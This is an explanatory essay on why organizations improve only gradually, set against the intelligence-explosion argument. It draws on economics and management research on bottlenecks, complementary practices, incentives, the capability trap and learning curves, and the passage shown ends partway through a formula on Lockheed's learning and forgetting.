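# What would let organizations suddenly improve themselves faster

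## The question and the argument behind it

An organization is a group of people coordinated toward some goal, together with the software and machines they use. Companies, hospitals, armies and open-source software projects are examples. Most try to improve their methods by retraining staff, buying new tools, changing reporting lines and copying what seems to work elsewhere. Their capabilities usually improve gradually, however, and economists and management researchers have long tried to explain why. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether something that improves itself could start to improve much faster, and what would have to change first.

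The argument about machines goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each design could produce a better designer. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe it as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. The idea does not require a single machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups.

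In an internet forum thread at the turn of 2012 to 2013, the participant who opened the discussion argued, in reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon, that organizations already do what people fear from future machines. If their computers count as part of them, organizations are better than any individual at the things they set out to do. They also spend money on improving further, by hiring analysts, buying computing power and paying for AI research. The same participant later gave the example of a software company that writes its own issue tracker, the program that records faults and who is fixing them. A better tracker helps the developers coordinate their next piece of work, which may be a further improvement to the tracker. Another participant pointed to Eclipse, a programming environment that its developers use to write Eclipse itself.

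An earlier version of the idea appeared in the 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether AI would improve suddenly. Hanson opened the debate with "Fund UberTool?", a piece about an imaginary company that asks investors to back a set of tools, each of which helps improve the others.

If such loops are common, why has no organization exploded? One commenter on the forum granted that organizations improve themselves all the time. What none of them has done is finish at a level that exceeds its starting point by an extremely large margin. The commenter's reasons for not expecting this to change come down to a short chain of steps:

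1. If an organization could easily become much more powerful, and wanted to, it would already be much more powerful than it is.
2. It isn't, so a sudden acceleration would need some specific new cause.
3. Being fully digital would be such a cause, because it would make self-modification easier. (Self-modification means that a system changes the code, training or procedures that determine its own behaviour.)
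4. Organizations are not fully digital, since they consist partly of people.
5. Digital self-modification therefore offers them no way to accelerate suddenly, unless someone can turn the whole organization into software.

Step 1 combines a claim about ease with a claim about motive. When improvement is slow, at least one of the two is missing, but we can't tell which from the slowness alone. A factory might waste a third of its material because nobody there knows how to waste less. Or the manager might know how, but would lose a bonus on this month's shipments by stopping the line to fix things. The factory's record would be equally flat in both cases, but training would help in the first and a different bonus would help in the second. Anyone who wants to know what could speed organizations up therefore has to find out which case is more common.

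Motive is also harder to identify in an organization than in a person. A change can be good for the organization but bad for the department that would have to carry it out, and then only part of the organization wants to improve. Another participant in the discussion objected that organizations have no goals at all, only leaders whose goals often conflict with those of the people below them. That goes too far, since an organization can reliably pursue an aim, as a restaurant chain does in selling hamburgers.

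The word "already" adds a further condition to step 1, because even an easy and welcome improvement takes time to adopt. The step therefore works well for opportunities that have existed for decades but badly for ones that appeared last year. Someone who applied it to a factory in the first year of electric motors would have wrongly concluded that the motors were of little use.

Step 3 has support, though how much digital form matters is disputed. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a page by the research project AI Impacts on what groups of people can teach us about advanced AI, notes that humans have no division between software and hardware and can't easily be separated into cognitive modules. Both facts limit how freely anyone can redesign an organization made of people. But Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used a Bayesian model of a reasoning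 agent (one that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability) to argue that self-modification alone can improve an agent's predictions only within important limits. If that is right, even an organization made entirely of software would need something from outside to improve past those limits, and being digital would contribute less than step 3 implies.

The move from step 4 to step 5 is the weakest in the chain. "Not fully digital" covers everything from a village bakery to a company whose software does nearly all the work while a dozen people watch. The conclusion follows only if the remaining people are a bottleneck, meaning they limit the whole so much that improving anything else adds little. The forum discussion got close to this point in an argument about Git, a program that tracks changes to source code. One side observed that people modify Git, but Git doesn't modify itself or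 them. The other side replied that the people do change, because they have to learn each new feature and retrain one another. I think most readers could accept both statements and still not know how fast the whole can go, which depends on how long the learning takes and how much of the work has to wait for it.

Another commenter rejected the premise that going digital would be sudden for anyone. The commenter argued that digitization replaces one system at a time, and that each system exists in many copies that take time to replace. Machine memory has overtaken human memory and digital cameras have overtaken the retina, yet overall improvement has stayed gradual through decades of such changes.

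The reply describes those decades fairly but is incomplete as a forecast, because replacing parts at a steady pace need not speed up the whole at a steady pace. Suppose a job has ten sequential steps that each take a day, and software can do any step in a hundredth of a day. Automating five steps cuts the job from ten days to 5.05, making the organization about twice as fast. With nine automated, the job takes 1.09 days, about nine times as fast as at the start. Automating the tenth cuts it to a tenth of a day, a hundred times as fast. The last replacement is no bigger than the others but accounts for most of the gain. However, software may be unable to do the last step, in which case the organization stays at about nine times its original speed.

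The same commenter accepted that a simple extrapolation of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, leads to rapid change at some point, but objected to the idea of leaps. So part of the disagreement was over what "sudden" means.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

Organizational capability is what an organization can reliably do with the people, routines and equipment it has. Organizational self-improvement means changes an organization makes to its own methods, tools, staff or structure that raise its capability. Productivity is output per unit of input, so it depends on which inputs are counted. If a hospital buys a machine and the same staff then perform twelve operations a day instead of ten, output per worker rises by 20 per cent. But if the machine costs as much as the two extra operations are worth, output per unit of all inputs combined may not rise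 at all.

Capability can rise "suddenly" in three ways. It can rise once and then continue improving at the old rate (a jump in level). The rate of improvement can rise once and stay at its new level (a higher rate). Or the rate can keep rising even though outside inputs, such as staff and computing power, do not grow (self-sustaining acceleration).

In the invented figures below, every organization starts with a capability of 100. Without any change, capability grows by 10 per cent a period. In the jump case, the organization makes a one-off gain of 50 per cent in period 1, on top of its ordinary growth. In the higher-rate case, it grows by 20 per cent every period. In the accelerating case, it grows by 10 per cent in the first period, then by 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent.

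| Period | No change | Jump in level | Higher rate | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 165 | 120 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 182 | 144 | 132 |
| 3 | 133 | 200 | 173 | 172 |
| 4 | 146 | 220 | 207 | 240 |
| 5 | 161 | 242 | 249 | 360 |

For three periods the jump looks the most impressive, although it hasn't changed the organization's ability to keep improving. In period 3 the higher rate and the acceleration produce almost the same total, so someone who saw only that period's totals could not tell them apart. A before-and-after comparison is therefore poor evidence of acceleration, however large the difference. Detecting acceleration takes several measurements in a row, and even those can mislead during a growth spurt, an acceleration that stops when a part that has not improved becomes the limit.

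Growth at a constant percentage rate can also sound more dramatic than it is. A blog post from CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest. The balance grows exponentially, but its owner will never see a "wealth explosion". At that rate the money takes about 70 years to double.

Acceleration also doesn't have to mean growth toward infinity at some fixed date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of self-improving AI, discusses growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a vertical asymptote, the point at which a curve rises without limit. The last column of the table shows this kind of growth if the pattern continues, since the percentage keeps rising but capability stays finite in every period.

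### The feedback factor

*New report*, the note that announced Yudkowsky's 2013 report, raises the question of whether a mind can reinvest the returns on improving itself, and whether the process would then "die out or blow up". The forum discussion framed this in terms of the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible, here called the feedback factor. A commenter compared it with uranium, where one splitting atom can set off others. The reaction fades if the average is below one and grows if it is above one.

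At a factor of 0.9, an initial 100 improvements lead to 90 more, which lead to 81, and so on. At a factor of 1.1, the same 100 lead to 110 more, which lead to 121.

| Round | New, factor 0.9 | Total, factor 0.9 | New, factor 1.1 | Total, factor 1.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 190 | 110 | 210 |
| 2 | 81 | 271 | 121 | 331 |
| 3 | 73 | 344 | 133 | 464 |
| 4 | 66 | 410 | 146 | 611 |
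| 5 | 59 | 469 | 161 | 772 |
| 6 | 53 | 522 | 177 | 949 |
| 7 | 48 | 570 | 195 | 1,144 |
| 8 | 43 | 613 | 214 | 1,358 |
| 9 | 39 | 651 | 236 | 1,594 |
| 10 | 35 | 686 | 259 | 1,853 |

The fading chain is still worth having. When the factor *f* is below one, the total approaches the starting number divided by (1 − *f*). Here that is 100 ÷ 0.1, or 1,000 improvements, ten times the original hundred.

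A factor above one makes the chain of improvements grow, but whether that counts as self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much each improvement adds to capability. If each adds the same fixed amount, the growth rate settles toward 10 per cent a round, which is constant exponential growth. If each raises capability by 0.1 per cent of its current level, the growth rate climbs from about 12 per cent in round 1 to about 30 per cent in round 10.

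The commenter who introduced the factor thought it was far below one for companies, but offered no measurements. A reply pointed out that some companies grow exponentially, as does the whole economy at a few per cent a year. But that growth is weak evidence about the factor, because companies and economies also take in new workers, equipment and ideas from outside.

Suppose the staff think of 100 improvements every round, independently of the earlier ones, and the factor is 0.9. The flow then settles at 1,000 improvements a round for as long as the staff keep supplying their 100. If the factor rises to 0.95, the flow eventually doubles to 2,000. An organization could therefore improve without end, and even speed up noticeably, while its factor stayed below one.

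The factor also doesn't include how long each round takes. At 1.1, the number of new improvements per round grows tenfold in a little over 24 rounds. That is about 24 years if a round takes a year, and less than six months if it takes a week. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round the generation time, and finds that growth toward a vertical asymptote is impossible unless this time rapidly approaches zero. If the factor is below 1, shorter rounds only make the improvements die out sooner.

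Company records, field experiments and natural experiments are relevant to ease and motive because they show what happens when organizations get new knowledge or new reasons to use it. Growth models, experiments with self-modifying software, and data from firms that use or develop AI are relevant to the feedback factor and the length of each round.

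## Economic theory: the bottlenecks and incentives that slow improvement

Economists and management researchers have offered many explanations for why organizations improve gradually. Some explanations involve bottlenecks, where everyone may want the organization to improve but one slow step or missing skill holds back the rest. Others involve incentives, where the people who could make a change would lose by it or wouldn't get to keep the gain. Removing an obstacle that only caps the level of capability gives a jump, while removing one that slows the rate of improvement can have a lasting effect.

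### Steps that wait for one another

If five of the ten sequential one-day steps in the earlier job become ten times as fast, rather than a hundred times as fast, the job takes 5 × 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 5.5 days. The whole job is then only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if those five steps took no time, the job would still take five days.

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes how much faster a whole job becomes when only some of its steps improve. If the improved steps took up a share *p* of the original time and become *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. However large *s* gets, the speed-up never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). That limit is 2 if the improved steps took up half of the original time, 10 if they took up 90%, and 100 if they took up 99%.

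An organization that handles many jobs in a row can gain even less. Suppose each of the ten steps has its own worker, who takes a day per job, and a new job enters every day. The organization then finishes one job a day. Speeding up five of the steps gets each job done sooner, but the other five workers still need a day per job, so the organization still finishes one job a day. Its output rises only when the slowest step gets faster.

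Slow steps limit an organization's level of performance. They also slow its improvement if it keeps working on the steps it already knows how to improve. Without any new invention, managers can put a second crew on a slow step, start later steps before earlier ones finish, or drop the slow step altogether. For some steps, none of these remedies works. For example, a medical trial that measures survival after five years has to follow patients for that long.

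### Tasks that multiply

Time adds up across steps, but quality can multiply. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took his title from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned in the cold. In his model a product needs *n* tasks, and the quality *q* of a task is the share of the product's full value that survives it on average. A *q* of 0.95 could describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95 per cent of the time and otherwise ruins the product. It could equally describe a worker who always takes 5 per cent off its value. Expected output is

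*k*^α × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *n* × *B*

where *k* is the amount of capital, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and *B* is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes. The part in brackets drives the results. With ten tasks at 0.95 each, it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or 0.60, so a product whose every step looks nearly perfect loses 40 per cent of its value.

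| Quality of every task | Value left after 5 tasks | After 10 tasks | After 20 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% |

An improvement to one task is worth more when the other tasks are already done well. Raising the quality of one task from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 2.5 percentage points of value if the other nine are at 0.95, and 3.7 points if they are at 0.99. Kremer considers what happens when quality halves in two tasks across a whole economy, such as machine maintenance and accounting. Production falls by 75 per cent, and so does the payoff from better work in all the other tasks. Workers in those tasks then have less reason to train, so quality drops further.

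Nor can an organization easily fix a weak point by spending money. In Kremer's model, two mediocre chefs can't replace one good chef, and the firms that bid most for a good worker are those whose other workers are already good, so a weak firm that wants one star will usually be outbid. Sometimes the weak input is outside the organization, such as an unreliable electricity supply. Kremer mentions that McDonald's could not buy good enough beef in Russia and was not allowed to import it, so the company arranged its own production. That solved the problem but added more steps that could go wrong.

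Multiplying task qualities together keeps the value of output low, but it also means that an organization improving all its tasks evenly gains more from each round than from the one before. With ten tasks, going from 0.90 to 0.91 everywhere adds 4 points of value, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 9. This acceleration is temporary because quality cannot exceed 100 per cent. The organization can then move on to a more complicated product, as Kremer's model predicts that firms with better workers will. The extra tasks use up some of the gain in quality, so the new product may have about as many faults as the old one.

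Inspection and rework loosen the constraint by catching mistakes before they ruin everything built on them. Plenty of work doesn't fit the model. Kremer presents the model as consistent with patterns such as the huge wage gaps between countries, and grants that each pattern may have other causes. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a later model of development, combines weak links in production with an opposite effect in consumption: when products are easy to substitute for one another, the most productive ones count disproportionately. Research teams can work this way too. If ten teams attack the same problem independently and each has a 20 per cent chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 per cent, and the failures do little harm.

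### Practices that pay only together

In Kremer's model, workers do better work when their colleagues do, and a better worker never makes the product worse. Changes to working practices, however, can make it worse. *Complementarities and Systems* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994) studies complementary practices, each of which is more profitable when the others are also in place. One of its examples is a factory's equipment and the range of products it makes. The yearly profits below are invented.

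| | Narrow product range | Wide product range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Specialized machines | 100 | 80 |
| Flexible machines | 85 | 130 |

The factory starts at the top left. If it only buys flexible machines, profit falls to 85, because the machines cost more and their flexibility goes unused. If it only widens the product range, profit falls to 80, because workers keep stopping the specialized machines to reset them. Doing both raises profit to 130. Flexible machines therefore reduce profit by 15 when the range is narrow but increase it by 50 when the range is wide. Mathematicians call this pattern supermodularity, meaning that the gain from raising one choice is at least as large when the other choice is already high.

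When two changes help only if made together, a careful manager who tries them one at a time will wrongly reject both, even though each trial correctly measures the effect of that change alone. Testing every combination isn't practical either, since ten yes-or-no practices give 1,024 of them. Milgrom and Roberts point out that even an organization that knows where it wants to go may be unable to change everything at once. It then has to pass through combinations that lower its performance, and may abandon the reform halfway.

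They use the idea to explain why foreign companies that copied single elements of Japanese management were often disappointed, while some that adopted many elements at about the same time did well. The explanation is plausible, but they call the essay interpretive and offer no formal model of the Japanese economy. Missing complements are also easy to blame after any failure. The theory is more convincing when it predicts which practices should appear together, as Milgrom and Roberts (1990) did for flexible equipment and quick response to the market in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*.

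Complementary practices keep an organization at a level of performance where every small change makes it worse. Successfully changing the whole set raises performance once, but doesn't change how fast the organization improves afterward unless one of the new practices is itself a better way of improving. The theory also predicts that years of little change can end in a large reorganization. When an outside change, such as a fall in the price of flexible machines, makes one practice more attractive, adopting it raises the return on the others, and adopting those raises the return on the first.

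Coordination helps organizations improve faster. *The Matrix of Change* describes a planning tool that managers use to map which practices support or obstruct each other before they decide what to change first, how fast to go, and whether to start at a new site, where there are no old practices to clash with. According to the article, information technology can make coordination harder because it removes the spare time and stock that used to separate one operation from the next.

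### Know-how that passes from person to person

A company that has found a better method still has to teach it to everyone who will use it. Much of the method is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people can't fully write down. A cook can write out a recipe but will struggle to describe how the sauce looks just before it burns. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), treated a firm's routines as its memory. The firm retains a procedure by carrying it out. Each employee knows how to respond to signals from the others, so nobody needs to know the whole procedure, and often nobody does.

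Reliance on unwritten know-how mainly limits how fast good methods spread, even between departments. It can also lower a firm's performance, because the firm may lose a skill when several people leave in the same year. Firms ease the constraint by writing down what they can, keeping teams together and sending experienced staff to work at new sites, though sending staff to new sites takes them away from their previous work.

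In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), Edith Penrose argued that a firm's existing managers limit how fast it can expand. New managers become fully useful only after they have worked with the team and learned the firm's people and methods. Experienced colleagues have to teach them while also running the firm, so a company can recruit managers faster than it can give them this experience.

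Suppose each experienced manager can bring one newcomer up to standard every four years without neglecting the rest of the job. The management team can then grow by about 25 per cent a year, whatever its starting size, and double in a little over three years. Penrose's constraint therefore limits how fast the team can grow, but not how large it can become. If better training cuts the four years to two, the team can grow by about 50 per cent a year, but self-sustaining acceleration would require the training time to keep falling.

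Penrose was writing about size, and a larger firm isn't necessarily more capable. But redesigning methods and training newcomers both take time from the same managers, so a company growing as fast as it can has little management time left for improving itself.

Even without any of this teaching, an industry could improve as badly run firms close and well-run ones expand, but these improvements probably accumulate less than they do in biology. Selection adds up over many generations of organisms because offspring closely resemble their parents, and firms resemble their parents much less. A successful restaurant that opens a second branch has to find another cook, and an employee who leaves to start a rival takes along only part of what made the first restaurant work.

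The loss makes a large difference over time. In a simple example, the firms that give rise to new ones in each generation are 10 per cent more productive than average (output per unit of all inputs). If their successors inherit the whole advantage, average productivity rises by 10 per cent a generation and reaches 2.6 times its starting level after ten generations. If the successors inherit only a fifth of it, average productivity rises by 2 per cent a generation and is 22 per cent higher after ten.

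Selection may also favour firms that don't change. Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) that people prefer to deal with organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Reliability requires stable routines, which are hard to change. On their account, a deep reorganization partly returns an old firm to the position of a new one, with unfamiliar roles and a higher risk of failure. Some firms will therefore fail because of a reform that would have improved them had they survived it.

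Weak inheritance slows improvement across a whole industry, but we can infer little from it about the level any one firm can reach. Franchise manuals and branches staffed by transferred teams make the copies more faithful, and software could make them much more so because it copies exactly.

### Improvements that don't pay the people who decide

The obstacles so far apply even to organizations that want to improve, but some have less reason to want to. Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopoly gains less from a better method than a competitive industry does, because it restricts output and so saves money on fewer units.

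A cost-cutting method can be worth less to a monopolist than to a competitive firm. Suppose customers buy 100 units a year, less one for each dollar of the price, and each unit costs $40 to make. A monopolist earns the most by charging $70, which sells 30 units for a profit of $900. If a new method cuts the unit cost to $30, the monopolist would charge $65, sell 35 units and earn $1,225, so the method is worth $325 a year to it. In a competitive market, the price is $40 and firms make no profit. If only one of them had the method, it could charge just under $40, sell 60 units and earn almost $600. A method that costs $450 a year to use would therefore be worth adopting for the competitive firm but not for the monopolist.

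Economists call this the replacement effect, because much of the monopolist's new profit only replaces profit it already had. The effect depends on the monopolist feeling safe, and a credible rival weakens it. If a newcomer would otherwise get the method and undercut the monopolist, the monopolist can't keep its old $900 by turning the method down. It then compares $1,225 with nothing, and will pay more for the method than the newcomer would. For a secure firm, the replacement effect can lower the level of performance by ruling out a particular improvement, and it slows the rate of improvement if the firm makes the same calculation about each new method.

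Switching to a new method also interrupts work. *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, 2012) starts from the fact that firms must sometimes cut output temporarily when they adopt a technology. They forgo profit on the lost or delayed sales, and firms with high margins forgo the most. *Creative disruption*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's account of this research, compares the disruption to the trouble of changing phone companies, but for a whole corporation.

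For instance, two firms each sell 1,000 units a month. A new method would save each firm $1 a unit, but switching to it would lose them two months of output. The first firm faces strong competition and makes a profit of 50 cents a unit, so switching costs it $1,000 in lost profit, which the savings repay in one month. The second faces little competition and makes a profit of $6 a unit, so switching costs it $12,000, which takes a year to repay. If an even better method will arrive six months after the switch, the first firm gains by switching now, but the second loses money.

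The disruption from switching methods mostly limits the rate of improvement, and it matters more the faster new methods arrive. A factory that loses two months to each switch and adopts a better method every six months spends a third of its time switching. It can reduce the loss by building up stock beforehand, changing one production line at a time, or running the old and new methods side by side until the new one works.

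A change that benefits a firm overall may still hurt some of its staff. Paul Milgrom, in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (1988), analysed the time that employees spend trying to sway decisions that affect them. Say a company could save $1 million a year by replacing four regional warehouses with one. The four warehouse managers would lose their posts, and they also know the most about the warehouses. They have a strong incentive to spend weeks writing reports about the risks of closing them. Each of the company's thousands of shareholders would gain too little from the change to write a report supporting it.

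These influence costs include the hours spent lobbying and any bad decisions that result. Companies can protect themselves by fixing some matters in advance, for example by promoting people strictly by seniority, so that there is nothing to lobby about. But such rules also prevent some good changes. Nelson and Winter similarly described routines as a truce between people with conflicting interests, and anyone who proposes to improve a routine may restart the conflict. Influence costs slow every contested change and permanently block some, so they limit both how fast a company improves and how good it can become. A company can weaken the opposition by guaranteeing the losers' jobs or pay, which it can afford whenever the change is worth more than the losses.

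Competition helps against the replacement effect, but rivals also copy each other's improvements. If a new method costs $300,000 to develop and earns an extra $100,000 a year until competitors adopt it, it is profitable only if they take more than three years to catch up. Copying improves the whole industry once a method exists, but it leads firms to develop new ones less often. Patents and secrecy restore some of the incentive to develop them.

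Tacit knowledge and complementary practices also make a firm hard to copy, since a rival who copies one visible piece of a system may get nothing from it. This makes some of the remedies above less attractive than they look. A firm that writes down everything its staff know can train people faster, but a departing employee can take that document to a competitor.

### The capability trap

Improvement can also stall in a firm where nobody lobbies and no rival copies. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, spent a decade on more than a dozen case studies of companies in industries from semiconductors to oil. They repeatedly found staff too busy producing to improve how they produced. They call this the capability trap, and it works as a loop:

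1. Output falls short of the target, and managers press for more.
2. Staff take fewer breaks and work overtime. This closes part of the gap, but the day has only so many hours.
3. To find more time, they skip maintenance, training, documentation and improvement meetings.
4. Output rises at once, because machines and skills take a while to deteriorate.
5. Later the machines break down more often and defects increase, so each hour of work produces less.
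6. The gap opens again, wider than before, and managers press harder.

The same loop can also speed up improvement. Staff who have time to fix the causes of breakdowns have fewer breakdowns to deal with, which leaves them more time to fix causes. Repenning and Sterman found this in the successful programs they studied, which were exceptions.

Step 4 causes the harm because it rewards the wrong choice at first. In the invented example below, a team works 40 hours a week and makes 10 units an hour. Each month it loses 5 per cent of its hourly output to wear, and each weekly hour of improvement work adds back 0.125 units an hour, so four hours a week just offset the loss. The table shows weekly output if the team keeps to four hours, cuts them to two, or raises them to six.

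| Month | Four hours of improvement | Two hours | Six hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 360 | 380 | 340 |
| 2 | 360 | 371 | 349 |
| 3 | 360 | 361 | 357 |
| 4 | 360 | 353 | 364 |
| 6 | 360 | 337 | 378 |
| 12 | 360 | 298 | 413 |
| 24 | 360 | 248 | 458 |

A manager whose bonus depends on the first quarter has an incentive to cut improvement time, because the two-hour team is ahead in all three months. The six-hour team takes until month 7 to make up its initial lost output, but after two years it produces nearly twice as much as the two-hour team. Real delays vary widely. Repenning and Sterman cite studies in which simple processes, such as machine yield in a workshop, took a few months to improve, while product development took several years or more.

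Managers miss this partly because they can't see everything their staff do. In an example from the article, managers want six more productive hours per person per week, so they increase the pressure. The staff find two hours by cutting breaks and web browsing, and take the other four from training and improvement without saying so. The managers see six extra hours and conclude that their people had been slacking, so they overestimate what pressure achieved by a factor of three. When performance drops months later, they increase the pressure again.

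Companies in the trap then make the habit permanent through promotion. They reward people who rescue late projects or get broken lines running again, and these people rise to senior posts and favour others like themselves. An improvement programme launched by senior managers may not help either. One firm spent millions on a new product development process while demanding 50 per cent more throughput within two years. When the process failed, managers blamed undisciplined engineers, but the engineers said they had never had time to take the courses.

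In the table, the hours a team spends on improvement determine both how fast its output changes and where it eventually settles (190 units a week for the two-hour team, 510 for the six-hour team). To escape the trap, a team has to accept worse results for a while, and people who don't expect the dip will take it as proof that the program has failed.

The chemical company Du Pont tried to prepare its staff for that. In 1991 it found that it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. A team there built a role-playing game that let employees experience the loop in a few hours. At plants that had adopted the program by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent, while at 23 comparable plants that hadn't, they rose by 7 per cent. This is encouraging but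 not conclusive, since better-run plants may have been quicker to join. Company-wide job cuts later took people off the program, and it could not expand as planned.

### Easy gains that nobody takes

British Petroleum's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, started using the same game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months, as the players had learned to expect, and the refinery then made large improvements. One team stopped the plant from burning off butane as waste. According to Repenning and Sterman, the job took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year, so it paid for itself in a little over a day. The team already had most of the materials, and its members had known about the problem and how to solve it for eight years.

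This is a counterexample to the premise that an organization would already have made any easy improvement it wanted. The refinery surely wanted the money, but nobody who knew about the butane believed they had the time or the power to do anything about it. A single case can't show how common such gains are, and a success story told by a program's admirers is especially likely to be extreme. The staff also had an unusual reason to try hard, since BP announced in 1996 that it would sell the refinery and then, when it found no buyer at a satisfactory price, that it would close it.

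Total quality management, a set of methods for finding and removing the causes of defects, provides broader evidence. Repenning and Sterman cite studies in which companies that seriously committed to it outperformed their competitors, though those companies may have been better managed to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit. They also cite a study which found that fewer than 10 per cent of the 1,000 largest American companies had well-developed programs. The methods had been famous for years by then, so lack of awareness is unlikely to explain why so few companies had such programs.

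One defence of the premise is that outsiders are bad at judging what is easy. Someone who looked at the factory with specialized machines might call flexible machines an obvious improvement, but they would be wrong unless the factory also widened its range of products. A change that looks easy may mean losing months of output or starting a fight between departments. Some of the changes that organizations pass up would therefore not be improvements once all their effects were counted. The butane case is different, because the team did the work and the savings followed.

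Organizations usually make an improvement when the person who knows about it also has the time and authority to act, and will see the benefit before the next performance review. When these conditions aren't met, easy improvements can go unmade for years, and an hour set aside for making them might achieve more than new knowledge.

Clearing a backlog of neglected fixes raises an organization's performance once. To raise its rate of improvement, the organization has to put some of the gains into further improvement. Suppose each fix takes an hour and prevents two hours of repairs before it wears out. If the staff spend all the saved time on similar fixes, each fix leads to two more, a feedback factor of 2. If managers move 60 per cent of the saved time into production, the factor falls to 0.8 and each round of fixes is smaller than the last. Even with a factor of 2, the growth can't last long,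 because the staff can't save more time than repairs take up. If repairs fill half the working week, eliminating them doubles the time left for everything else, and after that the team needs another source of improvement.

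## Historical records: how fast organizations have improved

### Learning curves

An organization can improve just by repeating its ordinary work. In 1936 the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labour, materials and overheads needed to build a plane all fell as a factory built more of them. His estimates led engineers to expect a saving of about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this pattern a learning curve and usually write it as

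*L* = *A* × *n*^θ

where *L* is the labour needed for the *n*th unit, *A* is the labour needed for the first, and θ is a negative number that measures how fast the organization learns. Each doubling of *n* cuts the labour per unit by a share of 1 − 2^θ, so a θ of −0.32 gives Wright's 20 per cent.

Suppose a team of fixed size builds machines one after another on a 20 per cent curve, and the first takes 100 working days.

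| Machines built so far | Days spent on the latest one | Days since the previous row |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 64 | 134 |
| 8 | 51 | 220 |
| 16 | 41 | 357 |
| 32 | 33 | 576 |
| 64 | 26 | 925 |

Each row brings the same percentage saving but takes at least 1.6 times as long to reach as the one before. This is because each doubling requires twice as many machines as the last, and each machine takes about 80 per cent as much work as before (2 × 0.8 = 1.6). The team's labour productivity (output per hour of labour) therefore keeps rising, but more slowly every year. To reach each new row in the same amount of time, the team would need 1.6 times as many staff as for the one before.

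By the same calculation, if each doubling halved the labour per machine, the same staff would complete every doubling in the same time, and productivity would grow at a constant rate. If each doubling saved more than half, the doublings would come faster and faster without any new staff. Wright's 20 per cent is well short of that, as are the savings of 12 to 24 per cent per doubling that Allan Searle's 1945 study found in American wartime shipyards.

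Even those savings may overstate what practice achieved. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) uses records from the US National Archives to re-examine the Liberty ships, cargo ships that American yards built to a standard design during the Second World War. The yards invested in equipment while their workers gained experience. Accounting for that investment changed the estimated rate of learning, because some of the apparent learning came from better equipment. Thompson also found evidence that the yards achieved part of the increase in productivity at the expense of quality. Experience, equipment and technical knowledge tend to grow together, so when a curve relates labour only to the number of units built, the effects of all three are attributed to experience.

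### Where organizations keep what they learn

In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) tested whether experienced workers hold most of what a factory has learned, which would mean that new workers have to learn it again. They used a large car maker's records of defects at hundreds of points along the production line at one assembly plant. Defects per car fell by roughly 70 per cent in the first eight weeks of a new production year, and much more slowly after that. A second shift, with different workers, started several weeks after the first. Its defect rate began close to the level the first shift had reached by then, so the new workers skipped most of the learning period.

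Levitt and colleagues concluded that the workers helped the plant learn but did not themselves hold most of the resulting knowledge. The plant kept track of faults and corrected the processes that caused them. For example, if a worker notices that a door seal keeps slipping, an engineer can change the clamp that holds it, and the next worker doesn't need to know there was a problem. The plant's defect rates show that an organization made of people can sometimes copy weeks of learning almost at once, though we can't infer from one plant how easily other skills transfer.

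Lockheed had much more trouble keeping what it learned. For *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) obtained the company's figures for the labour that went into each of the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. By plane 112, in the fifth year of production, the labour per plane had fallen to about a sixth of what the first had needed. The first 112 planes fit an ordinary learning curve, with labour per plane falling 30 per cent each time the total number built doubled. Labour per plane then rose to a new peak at plane 181, finished in March 1980.

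The obvious explanations don't account for this well. Machinists went on strike in late 1977, but production was already slow, and the peak came more than two years later. The higher costs didn't come from keeping idle staff during a slump either, since the peak came when output was high again. Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the plane in 1978, but that alone can't explain why the new version took more and more labour for about two years afterward.

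Benkard got a much better fit by letting experience wear off. In his model, a firm's experience changes each month according to

experience next month = 0.96 × experience this month + planes finished this month

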